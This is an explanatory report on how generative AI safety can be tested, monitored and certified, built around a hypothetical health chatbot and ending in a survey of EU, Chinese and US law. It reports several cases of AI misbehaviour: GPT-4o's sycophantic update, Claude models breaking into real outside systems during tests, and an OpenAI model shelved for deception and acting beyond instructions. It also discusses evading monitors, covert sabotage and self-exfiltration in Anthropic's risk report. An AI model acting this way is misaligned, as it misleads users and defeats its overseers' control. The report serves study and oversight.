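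Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that testing a general-purpose model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, and that regulators should concentrate on the uses.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The case for putting measures in the model is strongest for dangerous abilities. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish the safety of a system where it is used from concerns that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can explain how to make a bomb or escape human control. If a model has such an ability, every product built on that model starts with it. One company's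 filter protects only that company's product, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter.

Each argument seems right about a different kind of evidence. A test showing that a model can explain how to make a poison is a warning about every product that uses the model. But a model that refuses to explain during a test may comply when it is given a new instruction or connected to the web. Even a finding that the model lacks the ability can become outdated if somebody fine-tunes the model or adds tools.

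For the ministry, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies most directly to poisoning. A question about how much paracetamol is dangerous could come from a murderer or from a parent whose toddler has found the packet, and the chatbot can't tell which. Some of the protection has to come from outside the chatbot, such as limits on how many tablets a shop may sell at once. The reply implies that the ministry should also ask its supplier what the model can do without safeguards, and avoid buying a model with more dangerous abilities than a health chatbot needs.

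Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against the certificates themselves, because both already name a complete chatbot and its conditions of use. They also write mainly about misuse. They exclude people's overreliance on flawed medical advice from their essay's scope, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

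OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results instead. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had discussed that risk for some time.

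OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It then judged the trial with users partly by the same kind of rating, so a version that had learned to please people was likely to do well, however many users took part. Several other changes had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, and may have caused the problem only in combination.

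OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems like this even when the measurements look good. It has also added tests for sycophancy, which would detect the same failure again but not a new kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure.

### Watching the chatbot in use

A ministry could release its chatbot gradually, because tests before release can miss so much. If it gave the chatbot to 1% of users for a month, a fault that made one answer in 10,000 seriously harmful would produce about 10 such answers instead of 1,000. A gradual release limits the damage from any fault, even one that no test was designed to find, but somebody still has to notice the fault. OpenAI's small trial didn't reveal the flattery, which the company recognised from users' feedback and its own monitoring within two days of the full release.

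The ministry could then have its three clinicians read a random sample of live answers. A monthly sample of 1,000 would take them a combined 100 hours. These are real questions, so the sample reflects what people ask this month, including questions about a new drug or a new rumour. If the rate of false statements rose from 0.5% to 3%, the clinicians would find about 30 instead of about five. Serious harm is much harder to catch:

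| True rate of serious harm | Harmful answers a month | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.1% |

Looking at accounts instead of single answers can reveal other problems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that identifying misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into a model, partly because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account. The same records would show someone who asks about a mole every night for two months, a pattern neither certificate can cover. But the ministry would have to link and store each person's health questions, and many users would object.

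A chat record also ends with the last message, so it doesn't show whether the person with the headache went to hospital. To find out, the ministry needs reports from patients, doctors and coroners, like those that drug regulators collect. Such reports can also reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for.

Experience with AI medical devices suggests that such reports would start arriving early. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, cite a review of about 1,000 devices that the American regulator had cleared. Many of the recalls of those devices came within a year of clearance, and most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested.

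Incident reports are a bad way to estimate a rate, though. Suppose the ministry receives three credible reports of serious harm in a month, and Certificate A allows ten cases. If only one case in ten gets reported, the real number is about 30, three times the limit. The ministry doesn't know what share gets reported, and people who never realise the advice was wrong won't report anything.

### Testing again after a change

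The ministry also needs to retest the chatbot whenever something changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets the buyer's own standards. This works only if the ministry controls when updates arrive, so its contract should require a fixed version and advance notice. If the supplier makes token probabilities available, hourly checks on them could help reveal a change that the supplier didn't mention, but these checks can't show whether the change made the chatbot more dangerous.

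*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of questions, to see what has changed, and on a fresh set, to see how well the new version handles unfamiliar ones. It also suggests measuring drift as the share of questions where the type of outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a different type of outcome after an update, the drift is 5%. The update may not be the cause, because a model's results can vary even when the version stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study in which the same version of a model gave inconsistent results 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The assessor should therefore put the questions to the old release twice and use the difference as a baseline.

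The measure also misses changes in the content of an answer, so someone still has to check whether the answers are right. For example, if the old release's answer is to avoid ibuprofen with ramipril and the new release's answer is that the combination is fine, the drift for that question is zero because both releases answered it.

Frequent updates multiply the testing required. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, Certificate A would lapse at least twice in its six months, and each renewal would need another 3 million clean answers.

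## Combining the evidence into a safety case

The ministry's assessor could by now have 10,000 clean answers, a 90-hour search for jailbreaks, a proof about the dose software and a month of live answers from a small trial. None of these is nearly enough on its own to support Certificate A. Engineers in other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses to decide whether a car is ready for the road.

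### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has one main claim at the top. Its author splits that claim into sub-claims that together would make it true, and keeps splitting until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. The author also lists the assumptions and the doubts that, if correct, would defeat each sub-claim. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can then point to the step they reject.

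If the top claim is Certificate A, a short version for the chatbot might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of serious harm covers what matters | Clinicians wrote it and apply it to whole conversations | Harm that builds up over weeks |
| The test questions match the public's | A random sample from a limited trial | Volunteers who ask easier questions |
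| Clinicians recognise a harmful answer | A second panel rereads some of the answers | A mistake that both panels make |
| Serious harm is rarer than 1 in 1 million | 10,000 clean answers and the proof about doses | A failure too rare to appear in the sample |
| The chatbot treats testers and the public alike | A comparison of test answers with live ones | A difference too small or rare to detect |
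| The system stays the same for six months | A contract that fixes the version | An update that nobody announces |

The fourth row has the weakest evidence. Ten thousand clean answers show only that the rate is no higher than 1 in 3,300, which is 300 times the limit, and the proof covers only doses. The top claim would lack support even if every other row were certain.

Small doubts also add up. If the assessor is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26% if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 30% if they are not. To be 95% sure of the top claim regardless of how the sub-claims are related, the assessor would have to be about 99.2% sure of each.

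The same evidence can support a smaller claim. If the ministry opened the chatbot to 1% of users for a month, they would receive 100,000 answers. At the highest rate compatible with the test, about 30 of those answers would be seriously harmful. The ministry might well refuse to launch on those terms, but it would be basing its decision on a number that the evidence supports.

### Reactors, aircraft and the Nimrod

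Safety cases suit industries where serious accidents are too rare and too damaging to learn about by counting them. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site must write one and satisfy the regulator before starting up a reactor. Airliner designers must similarly show that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, and that combinations of faults that could cause one are extremely improbable. They estimate those probabilities partly from the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves.

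The ministry can borrow the single-fault rule. If the model leaves out the warning about ibuprofen and ramipril and nothing else in the chatbot would supply it, one fault is enough to hurt someone. A separate program that recognised the two drug names and added the leaflet's warning would fix that. The calculation is harder to borrow, because a language model isn't made of parts with known failure rates.

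A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case, which failed to identify the danger. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

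Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has generalized the criticism. She argues that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to keep their writers focused on what could go wrong.

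### Anthropic's chain of claims

AI companies have started to publish documents of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice exercise that rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff use. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

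Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model does something a reasonable person who understood the situation would object to. The report concentrates on eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. Honest mistakes, such as a wrong answer about ibuprofen, fall outside this part of the report.

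Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Of the unknown kinds, pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents,

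and the total is the sum over all three. Five of the report's eight main claims fill in this sum:

| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Catastrophe is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to be mitigated (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |

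Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

That leaves Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. The evidence is that they do badly at tasks such as disguising their actions or solving problems without writing out their reasoning. If models can't hide sabotage, then seeing none is good evidence that none has occurred. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

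The claims are therefore less independent than they look in the table. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its models contain no dangerous misalignment, and 90% sure that it would stop any harm if they did. If the two judgements were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be only 1%. But if there is a 5% chance that models can hide what they do in a way that makes both judgements wrong, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%.

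Anthropic itself lists the main doubts. Covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. Evaluation awareness may also be more common than it thinks, which would weaken the tests behind several claims. Taken at face value, the claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic settled on "low" because of the uncertainty.

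In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reviews the claims one by one and agrees with the overall rating, but finds several of the arguments weak. On Claim 6, he objects that nobody is likely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. On Claim 7, he argues that explaining how you dealt with eight listed dangers is poor evidence about a ninth.

His most concrete objection is to Claim 5, which depends on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour. The claim rests partly on the argument that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of catching one. But this calculation doesn't hold if all the attempts happen where nobody is looking, because their chances of detection are then not independent.

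During cybersecurity tests, a setup mistake gave Claude models internet access when the instructions said they had none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and those contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while preparing transcripts to share with the nonprofit METR.

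The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The serious cases were tests, not attempts at sabotage, so they don't refute Claim 5. But they show that a model could break into a real system in January without the company knowing until August.

All eight claim headings are reassuring, as we would expect from Leveson's criticism. But Anthropic also disclosed embarrassing facts in the report, including an unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. thezvi became slightly more positive about Anthropic because it had revealed so much that it didn't have to.

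### METR's review of the misalignment claims

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

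The reason for a rating matters as much as the rating itself, because some reasons weaken as models improve. A good filter that keeps a chatbot safe may still work next year, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker with each more capable release. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had already released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

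The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the published report.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they changed no conclusions and made only minor changes in response to its feedback. That is reassuring about this review, but a right to veto can affect what reviewers write even if it is never used.

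METR (2026) had already agreed with Anthropic's rating but not its reasoning in March, when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several sub-claims weak. Its agreement rested partly on the weeks the model had been in use without an incident, the same kind of evidence that the Nimrod's defenders had from 30 years of use.

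In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

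A rating can therefore be right even when the argument for it is poor. A correct rating still helps someone who only wants to know whether this model is dangerous today, but a poor argument is a serious problem for a certificate, because the next assessor will use the same argument on the next model.

### More access, and more redactions

METR had much more information when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. That section covers the risk that AI takes over much of AI development and speeds it up too much for people to manage. Anthropic's best tests of this risk had saturated, so the company had to rely more on judgement.

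Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to give notice before the danger becomes serious.

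The disagreement shows how hard it is to tie decisions to a threshold. Anthropic had changed this threshold's definition since its previous report. thezvi accepts that a company may sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but wants it to keep to its thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless. Otherwise, people will find reasons to change them whenever they get in the way of a release.

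More access also gave METR more information that it couldn't publish. A companion study by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

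Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so auditing them is premature. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the quality of the investigators' work. The November redactions prevented much of this scrutiny.

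### Evaluators inside the company

METR's wider access followed a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can still require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

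Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators who have seen it can tell the public what they concluded and why. The fourth break-in supports this, because it came to light when Anthropic had to gather transcripts for an outsider.

The opposing case appeared a month before the announcement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no:

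- METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to decline an audit.
- METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a programme whose money came from a funder backed by investors in Anthropic.
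- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- A bank can't send its supervisor home, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Some of this is hard to dispute. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially, and free use of its models is in some tension with the second criterion. But the publication terms have improved since September, when Anthropic could still edit METR's (2026) summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR's published criticism is also some evidence that it doesn't approve everything it evaluates.

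The objection about power is the strongest. If METR concluded that a model was dangerous, it could publish that view but couldn't stop the release. Access also doesn't make up for poor methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

The ministry should separate the people who write the safety case from the people who look for flaws in it. The second group should see the chatbot's internal records, have a guaranteed right to publish, and get the same fee whatever they find.

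### Why a failed test can be enough

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

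OpenAI didn't need a complete safety case to make that decision. A claim that a model is safe needs every sub-claim to hold, while one confirmed failure can defeat it. Even an unreliable test can therefore be a good reason to stop. Imagine that 20% of models like this one are unsafe, and that a test fails half of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. The result changes the picture as follows:

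| Result | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| After a failed test | 71% |
| After a passed test | 12% |

Failing an evaluation makes it likely that something is wrong with the model. Passing still leaves about a one-in-eight chance that something is wrong, which is far too high to certify the model.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If OpenAI was wrong to shelve the model, it lost time and money but could still fix the problem or try another model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it had wrongly approved a deceptive model, withdrawing it later would not have undone any harm the model had already done.

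Hsu and Arnesen found that some agents behave worse in tests than in real work, so a rule that blocks any model that fails a test will sometimes block one that would have behaved well. A developer also has to decide how bad a result must be to stop a release. OpenAI applied its own standard, and a company under more pressure to launch could have set a lower one after seeing the same results.

Withholding a model from the public also does not settle how the company's own staff may use it. Most of Anthropic's safeguard claims concern internal use, where a model may have access to research and code. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use.

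When a model fails a test, its developer will probably train it until it passes. The later pass is weaker evidence than a first-time pass, because the training may have only taught the model to do well on that test without removing the fault. The same would be true if the ministry's supplier fixed the chatbot using the questions it had got wrong. The assessor should write down in advance which failures will stop the launch, and keep some questions hidden from the supplier for the retest.

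## What the law can demand without a certificate

The ministry can decide which failures will stop its own launch. Legislators have a harder job, because a law must bind companies that would rather launch, and a court must be able to tell whether those companies obeyed it.

Product-safety law usually relies on a measurable limit, an accepted test and a tester who answers for the result. Under European toy rules, for example, no more than 2 milligrams of lead may leach from each kilogram of modelling clay. A laboratory soaks a sample in weak acid at body temperature, roughly as if a child had swallowed it, and measures the lead that dissolves. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent and can withdraw its approval if the work is bad. An inspector who finds 5 milligrams per kilogram can order the clay off the shelves without having to define "safe".

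Generative models lack most of this. Certificate A has a limit, but the ministry chose it, and none of the laws below sets a maximum rate of harm in use. Testing for such a limit would also be impractical, because it would take about 3 million clean answers. Competent testers exist, but governments are only starting to decide who qualifies as one. Legislators have therefore mostly required things officials can already check, such as whether a company published a safety plan and followed it.

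### "Appropriate" accuracy in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, works much like the toy rules. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard, says the Act regulates AI through the EU's existing product-safety system. Legislators set general requirements, and two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work out the technical details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard and lists it in the EU's official journal if it accurately reflects the law. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the Act.

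The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. These include systems that screen job applicants or sort emergency patients by urgency, and the AI in many medical devices. Companies must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. An error rate of 1% might be appropriate for giving general health information but unacceptable for sorting emergency patients. Technical standards were supposed to help companies decide what level is appropriate.

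Those standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one in July. The standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It covers quality management, so like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how an organisation works, not how often its product fails. The risk management standard is still under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

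The European Commission has also requested a standard on accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives the start date as 4 August 2026, two days after the accuracy requirement was originally due to apply to the first high-risk systems. The standard will offer terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard that broad is unlikely to specify how many false statements a health chatbot may make.

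In July the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements took effect. The delay is fair to companies, but it means nobody will have to meet even the vague requirement for more than another year.

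The same regulation takes a more practical approach to one harm. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The ban also covers the many image generators that could produce such pictures without being designed to, if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

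"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, but an investigator can begin a case without one. They can reproduce the failure, then compare the provider's safeguards with those of its competitors. This works because most people can recognise the banned output. It would work less well for bad medical advice, where the harm depends on who follows it.

### State-of-the-art testing

The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. But a provider can run every required test and still not know whether its model is safe.

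The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. An official who doubts a developer's result can now test the model.

Martino Lena objects that developers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. One example is how OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's refusals in tests of dangerous abilities. A model that refuses may be unable to do the task, or able but unwilling. OpenAI made the cautious choice to count refusals as successes, which treats the model as capable, and disclosed that it had done so. Another company could count refusals as failures and report that its model is much less capable.

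She proposes that the Commission's AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices. Each developer would then have to explain what it chose at each one. This would let officials see when one company's low risk score comes from an unusual scoring rule, though it wouldn't set a safety standard.

### China's pass marks

China does set numerical requirements. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document on how providers should test a generative AI service. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

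Under the 2024 document, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

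These rules come closest to the toy model because they set a limit, require a test and make somebody responsible for running it. But the limit applies to a bank of questions written by the provider, rather than to questions from the public. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which is ten times Certificate B's limit, although the two limits count different things.

The choice of risks matters even more for the ministry. Most of the 31 risks concern forbidden political content, discrimination, unfair business practices or violations of people's rights. Only one is inaccurate information, and the question bank has to contain only 20 questions about it. A test using a random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about ten of those. A health chatbot could get all ten wrong and still score 99% if its other answers were acceptable.

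The pass marks are still useful for rejecting bad services. An official can turn down a service that scores 80% without proving that it would hurt anybody, and the provider knows the rule in advance. A pass shows that the service did adequately on its provider's questions that day.

### Disclosure laws in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply mainly to developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws require them to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws' main terms. Only Illinois requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois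 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured for a risk to count as catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

In Illinois, a developer must also alert the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a required document or report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later one.

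These laws concern disasters. In Illinois, the deaths or injuries must come from a single incident, or the damage must exceed $1 billion. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Suppose a chatbot wrongly told thousands of people over a year that they could take ibuprofen with ramipril, and 60 of them were hospitalized. That would not count, because the injuries came from separate conversations and bad medical advice isn't on the list.

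Within their scope, the laws give officials information they would otherwise get only if a company volunteered it. A short reporting deadline matters when other developers may have the same weakness. But incident reports can't show how often incidents happen unless developers detect them, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of the break-ins by its models.

### What an auditor can sign

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law about frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California analysis, lists what the audit report must contain, which does not include a finding that the model is safe: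 whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, its internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that even this was impossible. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) pointed out that the bill required "generally accepted auditing standards" for the safety of frontier models when none existed. It also criticized the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk" in the May version of the bill, and asked whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable, or 0.01%. It said the audit would be "theater" without an answer.

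NetChoice is right that an auditor can't judge whether a risk is reasonable if nobody has defined the term. But an auditor can check whether a company did what it had promised. Accountants' professional standards already separate the two tasks, because an accountant may give an opinion only against criteria that are objective and measurable. "The developer ran every test in its framework" meets that requirement, while "the model is safe" does not. An auditor could therefore sign something like this:

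> In 2028, the developer ran every test listed in its framework and delayed one release because the framework required it. The developer missed two reporting deadlines. We did not assess whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Checking whether developers follow their own frameworks would be useful, since companies sometimes miss their own deadlines and relax their own rules. But a developer with lax thresholds can get a cleaner report than one with strict thresholds that it occasionally misses. The "Great American AI Act", a draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, tries to address this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have licensed verifiers assess both whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The verifiers would still need some basis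 for deciding what is adequate.

### How California's certificate disappeared

California's legislature tried to create something like the ministry's certificate, then removed it from the bill piece by piece. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves successive versions of the bill. An early version would have let private organisations certify AI models and applications as safe. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

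By July 2026 the certificate was gone, and a state commission was to write safety standards. An "advanced" standard would have included criteria for judging whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose, its users and the severity of possible harms. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to do this for medicine, finance, transport and every other field.

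The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September contains no safety standard. The state must publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, and organizations applying for recognition will propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire these organizations. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

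The change is clearest in one definition. In an earlier version, an auditor assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, but in the final version the auditor assesses the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An individual can't audit work they had a significant part in at the same company during the previous 12 months. Auditors must follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that they may not be.

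AB 1405 also has two requirements that the ministry could copy into its own contracts and that many published benchmark results would fail. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid, and each report must describe the audit's limitations, including evidence or systems the auditor couldn't see.

The verification scheme is voluntary and has no standard behind it, so critics could call the result empty. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations, but she saw the laws as a first step. Removing the presumption of reasonable care was probably wise because, with current tests, the presumption would have protected companies from lawsuits on evidence too weak to show that their products were safe.

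### Holding companies to their own numbers

A regulator can check whether a company told the truth about its product's accuracy, even if the regulator can't say how accurate the product must be. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software wrote summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

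Supporting that number by direct testing would have required qualified people to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Hospitals can then judge whether Pieces defines a "severe" error the same way they do.

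The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers nationally because it enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These are requests for evidence, and the FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

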